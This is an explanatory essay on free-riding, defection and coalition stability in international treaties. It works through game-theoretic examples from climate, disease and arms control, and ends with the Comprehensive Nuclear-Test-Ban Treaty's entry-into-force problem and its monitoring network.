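# Free-riding and defection in international agreements on climate, pandemics, nuclear arms and frontier AI: does everyone have to take part?

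## Staying out, cheating and leaving: the basic problem

In many international treaties, each state agrees to restrain itself, by burning less coal, catching fewer fish or building fewer missiles, because the others agree to do the same. The result is often a public good, the economists' term for something that one user can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from those who did not contribute. A stable climate is a public good. All countries share the same atmosphere however much they cut their emissions, so each has a reason to leave the cutting to others. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing in it. It is a large part of why states that would all gain from an agreement often end up with none, or with one that does little.

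A state can let its partners down in three ways. It may never join, as when the United States did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. It may join and then leave, as Canada left Kyoto in December 2011. Or it may stay in and cheat, openly or in secret. The economist Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) describes how the euro countries' pact to restrain one another's budgets broke down in late 2003, when the threat to punish offenders turned out not to be credible. Participation means joining an agreement, and compliance means doing what it requires after joining. Defection means cheating or leaving. It doesn't include staying out, because a state that never joined has made no commitment to break or abandon, though it may free-ride just as much.

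Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, argue that an effective climate treaty would have to give countries separate incentives to ratify with deep commitments, to stay in and to comply. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), argues that a penalty big enough to keep a party in a treaty is also big enough to stop it cheating. A party can usually withdraw by giving notice, after which it has nothing to comply with, and the worst it can plausibly do by cheating is to behave as it would have behaved outside. This argument works only if the other parties can see the cheating. A state that cheats in secret keeps the advantages of membership until somebody finds out, which is why arms treaties depend so heavily on inspection.

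### No authority above states

Governments solve the free-rider problem at home by compulsion. National defence is a public good, and the state funds it through compulsory taxes, sometimes conscripts soldiers, and prosecutes people who evade either. No authority above states has equivalent powers. Treaties bind their parties under international law, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform them in good faith, but no police force enforces this, and no rule obliges a state to sign in the first place. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that keeping it must serve each party's interests.

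Countries have escaped this constraint on some problems by bringing them inside a national border. Iceland extended its claim over the surrounding fishing grounds from three miles to four in 1930, and then in steps to two hundred in 1975. Once other countries recognised the claim, Iceland could keep foreign boats out and manage the fish under its own law. Barrett points out that such zones brought most of the world's commercial fisheries under national control. They do little for fish that migrate between zones, and countries cannot divide the atmosphere in this way.

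States nonetheless comply very well with the treaties they have signed, and scholars disagree about why. One explanation is that states follow custom and protect their reputations, because a state that breaks its word finds it harder to make the next agreement. Another is that states sign only what they would have been content to do anyway, or write obligations too weak to be worth breaking. Barrett finds both accounts incomplete because they neglect participation or conflate it with compliance. The objection is sound, since a compliance record covers only the states that signed, and those that would find compliance hardest may never have signed.

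### Two games that look alike

Game theorists model the free-rider problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett's example is the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share. Suppose, for illustration, that cutting pollution costs a country 3 and brings a benefit of 2 to each country, whichever one does the cutting. Each cell shows the United States' net gain first and Canada's second.

| | Canada cuts | Canada pollutes |
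|---|---|---|
| **United States cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **United States pollutes** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Canada cuts, the United States gets 1 by cutting and 2 by polluting. If Canada pollutes, the United States gets −1 by cutting and 0 by polluting. Polluting is better by 1 in either case, and the same holds for Canada, so both pollute and get 0 when they could each have had 1 by both cutting. Trust doesn't help, because the United States would still gain by polluting even if it were certain that Canada would cut.

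Now suppose the problem is an invasive weed, which spreads back across the water from any shore where it survives. Clearing its own shore still costs a country 3. Each country gets a benefit of 4 if both clear their shores, and no benefit if only one does.

| | Canada clears | Canada does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **United States clears** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **United States does nothing** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

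The reward for joint effort is the same as before, but neither country now gains by leaving the work to the other. If Canada clears its shore, the United States gets 1 by clearing too and 0 by not clearing. But a country that clears alone loses 3. This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Each country's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will act. If the United States puts the chance of Canada's clearing at *p*, its average payoff from clearing is *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3. This is more than the zero it gets by not clearing only when *p* exceeds three quarters, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma no value of *p* makes clearing the better choice.

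A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance problem can be hard to tell apart from outside, since states hold back and blame one another in both. Real cases may also combine the two. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett notes that countries are tempted to free-ride on emission cuts, and that each may also be unwilling to cut without assurance that others will too. The two problems need different remedies. Where only assurance is missing, clear pledges and good information about what others are doing may be enough. A prisoner's dilemma needs something that changes the payoffs, and in a talk on climate agreements Barrett judged the international system very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

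A trade penalty can sometimes turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that in the pollution table a country that cuts imposes a penalty worth 2 on a neighbour that does not. Polluting while the other cuts then brings 0 instead of 2, so cutting becomes the best reply to cutting. This assumes that the country that cuts is willing to impose the penalty.

This willingness is harder to find among more than two countries. On the Great Lakes, the threat to stop cutting if the other side stops is believable, because once Canada pollutes, the United States does better by polluting too (0 against −1). Suppose instead that there are ten countries, and each country's cut costs it 3 and brings 1 to every country, itself included. If all ten cut, each gets 7. If one stops while the rest carry on, it gets 9. The other nine could punish it by stopping as well. That would reduce its payoff from 9 to 0,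 but theirs would fall from 6 to 0, so the threat is hard to believe. Other countries did go ahead with Kyoto after the United States stayed out.

A well-known reply comes from the "folk theorems" of game theory, which show that players who are patient enough and expect to keep meeting can sustain full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to withhold it later. Barrett objects that this assumes the parties never renegotiate. Real governments do, and a defector can expect the others to renegotiate rather than go on harming themselves. Once the theory allows for renegotiation, three or more countries may be unable to sustain full cooperation through any self-enforcing treaty. He concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most, because large gains require stiff penalties against free-riders, and stiff penalties are the least credible.

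### How separate efforts combine

How much it matters if one party stays out depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that in many practical cases efforts do not simply add up, although economists had long assumed they did. Later writers have extended his list of the ways efforts can combine.

Cutting a tonne of greenhouse gas emissions has the same effect wherever it happens, so a country's absence from a climate agreement matters in proportion to how much it emits. Hovi and colleagues estimate that eliminating all of Norway's emissions would reduce the world total by only about 0.15%. The G20 countries together account for roughly 80%. A climate agreement can therefore work without very small countries, but not if many large ones stay out, and each large country still has a reason to leave the cuts to the others.

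Countries that stay out may also undo part of what members achieve, through leakage: the restrained activity moves to outsiders or grows among them. If members of a treaty raise costs for their own heavy industry, some production shifts to countries that impose no such costs. If members cut emissions by 100 tonnes and outsiders emit 30 more as a result, the net cut is 70 tonnes. Leakage can also happen without trade. Where each further cut is worth less than the one before, a country has less reason to cut when others are cutting. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* describes the same displacement under forest conservation policies, and cites research that found it was generally smaller where international collaboration was broad.

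In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on the party that does least. Hirshleifer's example was an island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Disease eradication is similar, since one country where the disease persists can reinfect the rest. Every party is indispensable, but the temptation to free-ride is weak, because an islander who skimps on his own stretch floods himself along with his neighbours. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply tends to be much milder than in the adding-up case. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported laboratory experiments that supported this. However, players in a laboratory can all contribute, while a government in the middle of a civil war may not be able to. Mistrust can also lead countries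 to do too little. A pathogen released by terrorists in one country would threaten all of them, and since no country can count on the others to prevent an attack, Barrett expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on stockpiling vaccine for themselves.

Other goods produce no result at all until total effort reaches a threshold. The ITER fusion reactor, which several governments fund jointly, is an example, because half a reactor produces no knowledge about fusion. Suppose such a machine costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of five countries. None would build it alone, but if each pays 20, each comes out 10 ahead. The threshold gives a country good reason to pay only as long as it believes the project would fail without its share. The other four could cover that share by paying 25 each and still come out 5 ahead. A country that expects them to do so has good reason to refuse,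 because it would get its 30 for nothing.

Some goods need only one party's effort. A private American foundation, the March of Dimes, paid for research on both of the main polio vaccines, and the whole world has used them since. Hirshleifer called this the best-shot case. No treaty is needed when one country gains enough to pay the whole cost, as Barrett judges the United States did with polio. Yet Hirshleifer found best-shot goods the most prone to undersupply, because a possible supplier may wait for someone else, and will in any case ignore what the good is worth to the rest of the world. Vaccines against diseases that afflict only poor countries have been undersupplied as a result. According to a figure Barrett quotes for 2000, a tenth of the world's health research money went to the diseases that made up nine tenths of the burden on the world's poorest people.

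Arms agreements differ from these cases because the countries involved are rivals. A country welcomes its neighbour's emission cuts or vaccine research, but it wants a rival to have fewer missiles than it has itself, and one side's gain is to that extent the other's loss. A country that stays out of a climate treaty makes the members' efforts less worthwhile, while a rival that stays out of an arms treaty can leave the members worse off than if they had signed nothing, because their restraint gives it the lead. In the pollution table, the country that acted alone lost 1; in an arms race, the equivalent outcome might be a military defeat. Agreement is still possible because the rivalry is seldom total. Both sides save money by building less, and both would rather avoid a war that neither expects to win.

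### Does everyone have to take part?

Asking whether everyone has to take part can mean three things: whether an agreement needs everyone to hold together, whether it needs everyone to achieve its purpose, and whether a particular country should join before everyone else has. The answers can differ widely, as the ten countries from the earlier example show. If six of them sign and cut, each member gets 6 in benefits and pays 3, for a net gain of 3, while each outsider gets 6 and pays nothing.

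All six members are better off than with no agreement, when every country gets 0. In this example, the same is true of any agreement with at least four members, so a country can gain from an agreement even if not all ten join. But it will also consider what happens if it refuses. If the agreement would collapse without it, the country gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs. If the other five would continue without it, the country gets 5 by refusing, so it stays out.

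Every member can make that second comparison, so the agreement of six is unstable. A coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Because stability depends on these incentives, a smaller group may be stable even when a group that includes everybody is not.

Whether six are enough depends on the agreement's purpose. They deliver six tenths of the possible cuts, which is enough to halve emissions but not to end them. If the ten were trying to eradicate a disease, even nine would not be enough. An agreement is effective if it achieves its purpose. Hovi and colleagues distinguish this from easier tests of success, such as whether negotiators agreed on a text or whether the text contains commitments to cut emissions. Kyoto passes both of those tests, but they judge that it came nowhere near being effective.

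A stable agreement can be quite ineffective even if every country joins it. Barrett describes treaties in which all the interested states take part and comply, but each does far too little, because heavier obligations would have driven some of them out. He counts this as free-riding too, although nobody has stayed out, cheated or left. Harstad discusses a related puzzle in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Joining an environmental treaty is like contributing to a public good, since the members' restraint benefits outsiders, so simple theory gives little reason to expect many countries to volunteer. Yet the average environmental agreement has 25 members. Some of those treaties may have attracted so many members because they required so little of them.

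## Why voluntary coalitions stay small, and what could enlarge them

Economists usually model treaty membership as a two-stage game. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose their emission cuts together to maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself. The model assumes that members comply, so it deals only with participation.

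A coalition is considered stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces this test to a 1983 paper by d'Aspremont and colleagues on price-fixing cartels. A firm outside a cartel benefits from the high price without having to limit its own sales, much as a country outside a climate treaty benefits from the members' emissions cuts. Carraro and Siniscalco applied the test to environmental treaties in 1993, as did Barrett (1994) in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. They found that without further inducements only a few countries would join, typically two or three.

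### Three countries out of ten

In this version of the earlier example, each of the ten countries chooses how much to cut, not just whether to cut. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, wherever it is made. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country's payoff is total abatement, the sum of all countries' cuts, minus half the square of its own cut.

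With these costs, a country that has already cut *q* units pays about *q* per unit to cut slightly more. A country outside the coalition counts only its own benefit of 1 per unit, so it cuts one unit. In a coalition of *k* countries, each unit is worth *k* to the members together, so each member cuts *k* units. Total abatement is *k*² from the members plus 10 − *k* from the outsiders.

| Members | Total abatement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
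|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 22 | 39.5 |
| 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

When all ten countries take part, each gets 50, more than five times what it gets with no agreement. But a country that leaves while the other nine stay in gets 81.5. The nine no longer count the leaver's benefit when they set their targets, so each cuts 9 instead of 10. Total abatement falls from 100 to 82, which reduces the leaver's benefit by 18, but its abatement costs fall from 50 to 0.5.

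The same comparison works for a coalition of any size. A member of a coalition of *k* gets *k*² + (10 − *k*) − *k*²/2. If it leaves, it gets (*k* − 1)² + (11 − *k*) − 1/2, so its gain from leaving is (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2. Members therefore stay only if (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, which rules out any coalition larger than three. In a coalition of three, a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. A fourth country would stay out, because it would get 15.5 outside the coalition and 14 inside.

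Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, assume that a country joins when it is indifferent, which makes three the only stable size. They also divide the decision to join into two steps, which shows why the limit is so low. First, the newcomer raises its own cut to the level of the existing members, which in this example leaves it worse off by (*k* − 2)²/2, where *k* is the coalition's size including the newcomer. Then all the members, including the newcomer, raise their cuts by one more unit, which gains the newcomer one half, whatever the coalition's size. The loss in the first step is also one half for the third member, but it is 32 for the tenth.

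A coalition of three countries raises the ten countries' combined payoff from 95 to 143, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 500, so the coalition captures about 12% of the possible gain. Seven eighths of what it captures goes to the countries outside it. By Karp and Simon's formula, a coalition would capture two thirds of the possible gain if there were only four countries in the world, and about 0.1% if there were a hundred. Making cuts cheaper or more expensive across the board changes neither the number of members nor the share of the possible gain they capture. Barrett's 1994 article likewise concluded that where many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty achieves little more than having no treaty. Karp and Simon cite several laboratory studies from 2009 that moderately supported the prediction of low participation.

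The example favours treaties in one respect, because it assumes outsiders always cut one unit and so leaves out leakage, where outsiders cut less in response to members cutting more. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) gives a case with three countries in which two form a pact and raise their contributions from 1/4 to 1/3 each. The third drops from 1/4 to 1/6, and the pair end up slightly worse off than with no pact. Adding leakage need not shrink the stable coalition much further, because it is already small. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that a stable coalition has at most four members when benefits and costs are both quadratic, however many countries there are.

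### If the others do not carry on

The leaver gets 81.5 only if the other nine countries keep making large cuts after it leaves. If they instead abandoned the treaty and each went back to cutting one unit, the leaver would get 9.5 rather than the 50 it would get by staying, so no country would leave.

In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, Tulkens and Chander (1997) built a theory of full cooperation on an assumption of this kind. The core of a game is the set of ways to divide the full coalition's payoff that no smaller group could improve on by leaving. Whether any such division exists depends on what the group expects everyone else to do. Tulkens and Chander proved that if the others split up and act individually, there is a plan of cuts and payments that no smaller group can improve on. The ten equal countries need no payments. A breakaway group of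 *k* countries would get the members' payoff in the table, because every country outside it would cut one unit. Even in a group of nine, each member would get only 41.5, compared with 50 under full cooperation.

The two theories use the same countries and the same costs, but reach opposite answers because they differ on what happens after a country leaves. The threat to dissolve the coalition is as hard to believe here as in the simpler example, since each of the nine remaining members would lose 32 by carrying it out (getting 9.5 instead of 41.5). A milder response would be enough. If the nine cut 5.5 each instead of 9, the leaver would get 50, no more than it had as a member, and each of the nine would lose about 6. A government that has just watched a partner leave may find even that loss too large. Countries can write such a response into a treaty, for example by having it lapse if membership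 falls too low, though the remaining parties could always agree to revive it.

Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defended the prediction of full cooperation by assuming that coalitions can merge or break apart freely and care about the final outcome rather than the first step. Other economists have assumed such foresight without assuming total collapse. Grabisch and colleagues describe one such approach, by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, in which a country considering leaving works out which others would follow.

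In the ten-country example, this makes larger coalitions possible. A country that left a coalition of five would get 21.5 if the other four stayed together. But another would then leave, because a member of a coalition of four gets 14, while an outsider to a coalition of three gets 15.5. The first country to leave would therefore end up with 15.5, less than the 17.5 it gets as a member, so it stays. A coalition of eight can hold together in the same way. One departure would set off others until five members remained, and the first country to leave would get 29.5 instead of 34. The full coalition of ten still fails, because a country that leaves can expect only one more to follow. The other eight would stay, and it would get 65.5 instead of 50.

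A coalition of eight members delivers 66 units of abatement, four times as much as a coalition of three. But this result depends on each government foreseeing a whole chain of departures and trusting that the others foresee it too. The two outsiders also get almost twice what members get, so every country would like to be one of them.

### Punishments that survive renegotiation

Real countries deal with each other repeatedly, so punishing a country that leaves might be worthwhile if it brought that country back. In the example, each of the nine remaining countries would lose 32 in a year without a treaty and gain 8.5 in every later year if the tenth returned for good, so they would recover the loss in under four years. But the earlier objection about renegotiation still applies, because once the treaty has lapsed, all ten would rather restore it immediately than continue the punishment.

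Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, later published as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999), looked for punishments that survive this objection, using the simpler kind of game in which countries either cut or do not. The best he found is a rule called Getting-Even. A country that has defected must cut while all the others stop, for as many rounds as it defected, and then everyone resumes cutting. The punishers gain from this because they benefit from the defector's cuts without making their own.

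The punishers must prefer punishing the defector to forgiving it immediately. In the earlier example, where a cut cost 3 and was worth 1 to every country, each of the nine punishers gets 1 in a round of punishment and would get 7 by forgiving, so the punishment is not credible. In general, if a cut costs *c* and is worth 1 to every country, full cooperation can last only among *c* + 1 countries or fewer, which means at most four when the cost is 3. Having only some of the nine punish doesn't help, because those that kept cutting would lose out and press for forgiveness.

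Even when Barrett assumed that states always keep the treaties they sign, the limit in the case just described did not change. Four countries join and six stay out. If they decide in turn, refusing early and firmly is an advantage. The first six refuse, and the last four join because by then no treaty would be worth having without them.

The limit on coalition size is partly due to the assumption that countries can only cut emissions or not cut them. A country making amends for defecting can therefore offer the others only one ordinary cut. If it could cut much more deeply for a while, or pay compensation, the others would have more reason to insist on the punishment, although the defector would have less reason to accept it.

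Harstad's model shows how the threat of a short agreement could persuade more countries to join. In the model, countries both limit emissions and invest in green technology, and the members decide how long their agreement will run. Very few countries join when the treaty covers investment as well as emissions, but the coalition can be much larger when it covers only emissions. If a country that was expected to join such a treaty stays out, the others expect it back at the next round of talks, so they sign a short agreement rather than commit themselves for years without it. A short agreement discourages investment, since a country with plenty of clean energy can expect to face demands for deeper cuts when talks reopen. Less investment means more pollution later, which also harms the absent country. The threat is credible because the members would choose a short agreement anyway. However,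 the model has several possible outcomes, some with small coalitions, and Harstad can only suggest that likely participants might steer towards a large one by announcing a target for membership.

### Large coalitions that add little

Under Barrett's rule, a coalition can be very large. If a cut costs the country making it 149 and is worth 1 to every country, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 150 − 149 = 1. In the earlier example of ten countries, raising the cost of a cut from 3 to 9 would bring all ten into a stable treaty, because nine would gain nothing by cutting without the tenth. It would also reduce each country's gain from full cooperation from 7 to 1. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can include nearly every country only when the gains from cooperating are small.

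Barrett uses "gains" to mean the improvement over what countries would do anyway, which can be small even when the problem is serious. In the case of the ozone layer, he argued that a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was worth so much to each industrial country that it would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased the chemicals out, had the narrower tasks of bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. A publication of the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, asked whether the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992, each signed by about 150 countries, had achieved full cooperation or merely written down what those countries would have done anyway.

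A broad treaty with modest aims may nevertheless achieve more than a narrow, ambitious one, according to work by Barrett (2002) and by Finus and Maus (2008) that Karp and Simon report. The main ten-country example shows how. Suppose a treaty requires each member to make only 35% of the cut that would be best for the group. If all ten countries join, each cuts 3.5 and gets 28.88. If one leaves, the other nine lower their cuts to 3.15 and the leaver gets 28.85, so it stays. Total abatement is 35, against 16 with the ambitious coalition of three, and the ten countries capture nearly half of the possible gain. This works only if the nine lower their cuts when a member leaves, because if they kept to 3.5, the leaver would get 32.

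Karp and Simon challenged this pessimism by pointing out that all the earlier models assumed the cost of each additional unit of abatement rises at a steady or increasing rate. If every unit is worth the same, a stable coalition can have at most three members when that cost rises steadily, and at most two when it rises ever more steeply. But if the rise slows over some range, a coalition of any size can be stable, including one that all countries join. Such a slowdown is quite plausible where countries choose between technologies.

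For example, suppose that ten countries burn coal. Switching to gas prevents half a unit of emissions and costs a country 0.6, while switching to solar prevents a whole unit and costs 5.4. Each unit prevented is worth 1 to every country, so none would switch alone. If all ten use solar, each gets 10 − 5.4 = 4.6. If one leaves and goes back to coal, the other nine would each get 3.9 with gas but only 3.6 with solar, so they switch to gas. The leaver then gets 4.5, less than the 4.6 it would have got by staying. The nine switch because gas is better for them, but doing so also punishes the leaver.

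The full coalition is stable only at certain costs, however. If solar cost 5 instead of 5.4, the other nine countries would keep using it after one left, so a country would get 9 by leaving and only 5 by staying. Cheaper clean energy would therefore break up the coalition. A solar cost of 5.6 would break it up too, because staying would be worth 4.4 and leaving 4.5. A treaty between only two countries, both using gas, is also stable, and the model gives no reason to expect the larger treaty rather than the smaller. In the main example, which has smooth costs, Karp and Simon's construction needs a much bigger change: ten members would have to find it worthwhile to cut 73 units each, while nine would cut only 9 each. Karp and Simon have shown that treaty coalitions need not be small, but they note that whether a large one is stable may depend sensitively on the particular costs.

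### Unequal countries, payments and regional groups

Real countries differ in size, wealth and exposure to harm. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, which found that unequal countries can form large stable coalitions, but only if they include members that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. Those members contribute little, so the larger coalition hardly reduces emissions.

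Payments between countries could make better use of the differences between them, but they achieve nothing when the countries are all alike. In the main example, four members get 56 in total, and each could get 15.5 by leaving. Keeping all four would take at least 62, so no division of the 56 is enough.

When countries are unequal, payments between them can enlarge a coalition, as a four-country example from Grabisch and colleagues illustrates. Pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. Country 4 would get 3.61 in a coalition with countries 1 and 2 but gets 4.50 outside, so it has no reason to join without payment. Its joining would be worth 0.89 to each of the other two. If each paid it 0.45, country 4 would do slightly better inside, and neither of the others would gain by leaving. The payments work because country 4's cuts cost it less than they are worth to its partners.

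Outsiders might also pay a country to join. In the main example, a fourth country that joins the coalition of three loses 1.5, while each of the six countries still outside gains 6. Any one of the six could cover that loss alone and still gain, but each would rather another did. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 2019 model by Ansink and colleagues in which countries can support a coalition without joining it. The model found that some would do so under mild conditions.

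Countries could also sign several treaties instead of one. Suppose nine of the ten equal countries form three regional groups of three, and each group considers only its own members. Total abatement rises from 16 to 28, and each member gets 23.5 instead of 11.5. A member that left its group would still get 23.5, and one that moved to another group would get 22. The tenth country gets 27.5 alone and would get 26 by joining a group. Regional groups therefore achieve more than a single small coalition without requiring any country to act against its interests. The advantage would be smaller if outsiders or other groups cut less in response to one group cutting more.

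### Growing towards a full coalition

Small agreements might also be a first step towards larger ones. Grabisch and colleagues model countries joining or leaving an agreement one at a time, with each move more likely the more the country gains from it. In their four-country example, the process always ends with an agreement between two of the three countries that pollution harms.

Grabisch and colleagues then add a penalty for leaving, such as damage to a country's reputation. Once the penalty reaches 1.42, the amount country 4 would gain by leaving the full coalition, no country leaves any coalition and the full one becomes stable. But the penalty doesn't give outsiders a reason to join. The process can still end at one of the pairs, and by the probabilities they calculate, it reaches the full coalition only 19% of the time, when country 4 happens to move first. In the larger example, a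 penalty of 31.5 would keep all ten countries in a full coalition that already existed, but a coalition of three would still fail to attract a fourth.

Grabisch and colleagues reply that countries with foresight would choose a path to the full coalition under their proposed sharing rule, which gives each country the amount by which its joining raises the coalition's total payoff. Country 4 gets 4.50 if it goes first, the same as it would have had outside, and the other three each do better on average than they would in a pair. But the order of joining matters a great deal. Country 3 gets 4.37 if it joins last and 1.81 if it joins right after country 4, so it has a reason to wait.

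Heitzig studied the same question with agreements that can nest inside one another, as when two regional carbon markets link up. In the model, an agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers, and the signatories share the surplus it creates. Heitzig proved that countries never leave a full coalition once they reach it, however patient they are, even if any member can cancel the agreement on its own.

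It is still an open question whether the players always reach the full coalition. Heitzig proved that they do if there are only three players, if the players care little enough about the future, or if every player prefers every version of the full coalition to every partial arrangement. The ten equal countries do not meet the last condition, because a country that stays outside a coalition of nine gets 81.5, while an equal share of full cooperation is 50. If none of the conditions holds, the players might keep forming and dissolving partial agreements forever. Heitzig showed that they cannot do this in a fixed rotation, but could not rule out that they do it at random.

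Disagreement over shares could hold them up. Suppose three of the ten countries have already formed their coalition, and all ten then sign a global treaty and divide its surplus equally. The surplus is 500 − 143 = 357, so each country gets 35.7 on top of what it already had. The three early members end up with 47.2 each and the seven former free-riders with 51.2 each. Every country would therefore like others to go first. Patience makes this worse, because a patient country loses little by holding out for a better share. Heitzig found that the problem eases if signatories divide the long-run gains from an agreement instead of the immediate ones. If every agreement then benefits its signatories as a group, the full coalition forms in at most n − 1 steps, where n is the number of players.

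These results generously assume that countries can make each other payments of any size and that an agreement ends if it loses a member. Heitzig did not analyse what happens when one country withdraws and the rest carry on, the case that limited the ten countries to a coalition of three. His proof that a full coalition lasts therefore resembles Tulkens and Chander's result more than it answers Barrett's.

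Heitzig's model also keeps payoffs the same from one period to the next, but they change as the climate warms. In the model in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), rising temperatures widen the gap between members' and outsiders' emissions, and stable coalitions shrink over time.

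## Treaties that bind only once enough parties have joined

Negotiators can include a minimum participation clause, under which a treaty binds nobody until a stated number or set of parties has joined. If a country's refusal would stop the treaty from taking effect, that country can't free-ride on it, because the others won't make the agreed cuts.

In the ten-country example, each member of a coalition of six gets 22. If the treaty has no minimum membership, a member would get 29.5 by leaving, because the other five would go on making large cuts. If the treaty needs six members to take effect and one of the six refuses to join, every country goes back to cutting one unit, and the country that refused gets 9.5. Each of the six therefore does better by joining. The other four stay out because each gets 39.5 as an outsider and would get only 27.5 as a seventh member.

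The clause also makes it safe to sign early, because a country that signs doesn't have to cut emissions unless five others sign too. But the clause doesn't determine which six countries will sign, so all ten may hold back, hoping that enough others will sign.

### Would the treaty really lapse?

If only five countries are willing to join, each would get 17.5 by going ahead anyway and 9.5 by letting the treaty lapse. A country that expects them to go ahead will refuse to be the sixth, because it would get 29.5 by staying out and 22 by joining. The prospect of further departures doesn't give it a reason to join, because the previous section showed that a coalition of five holds together once it exists.

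The threat that a treaty will fail without a particular country is more believable before the treaty takes effect than afterwards. If a treaty needs six parties, five countries that wanted to go ahead without the sixth would have to change the clause or negotiate a new treaty, which takes time and may reopen other disputes. Once a treaty is in force, it does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its own text provides otherwise (Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). The Kyoto Protocol had no such provision, and it continued after Canada left. An ordinary participation clause therefore does much more to discourage countries from staying out than from leaving later.

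### The cost of requiring everyone

If the ten countries set the threshold at ten and all join, each gets 50, the best result for the group. But if even one refuses, each gets only 9.5, and a government may refuse for reasons other than free-riding, such as opposition in parliament. If each country has a 5% chance of being unable to ratify, all ten will ratify only about 60% of the time, so the average payoff is about 34.

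If the treaty needed eight of the ten countries to take effect, a country that had planned to stay out would step in if one of the eight failed to join, because otherwise there would be no treaty. The treaty would then succeed about 99% of the time. The average payoff across all ten countries would be about 40, even though two of them made no special effort. Requiring every country to join becomes riskier as the group grows. If 44 states each had a 5% chance of failing to ratify, all 44 would ratify only about one time in ten.

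Unanimity also gives the last country to ratify much bargaining power. Once nine of the ten countries have ratified, ratification by the tenth is worth 40.5 to each of them, or 364.5 in total, and the tenth can demand a share of that. With a threshold of eight, the others could turn to a different country if one asked for too much.

### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna preparing for that day. Any one of these states, all of which have nuclear technology, can keep the treaty from taking effect.

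By late 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44. CTBTO (2026) lists the missing nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

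None of the nine missing states is decisive in the way each of the six countries in the example was. Any one of them can block the treaty but cannot bring it into force alone. If Egypt ratified tomorrow, the treaty would still need the other eight. These states also lose less by refusing than the example suggests, because the major nuclear powers have largely stopped testing anyway.

Nuclear tests have taken place on ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, according to the CTBTO, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has tested this century. No state is known to have tested after signing the treaty, although the United States has accused China and Russia of very small secret tests. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that both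 deny it.

The signatories have also built most of the monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. More than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are running, and the network has detected all of North Korea's declared tests. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the journalist Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that Russia was still operating its 32 facilities and sending their data to Vienna. The network can now detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, half the size its designers aimed to detect. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tonnes.

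Funding is a weaker point for the CTBTO, which had collected 84.3% of the dollar portion of its 2025 dues by the end of that year, down from 95.4% a year earlier. Some states may have just been late to pay.

The most important missing element is on-site inspection, which cannot take place until the treaty enters into force. On 22 June 2020 the network recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, in the region of China's Lop Nur test site. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a nuclear test there in June 2020. The CTBTO replied that the events were far below the 500-tonne level and that it could not determine their cause from its data alone. Inspectors might have settled the question. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia.

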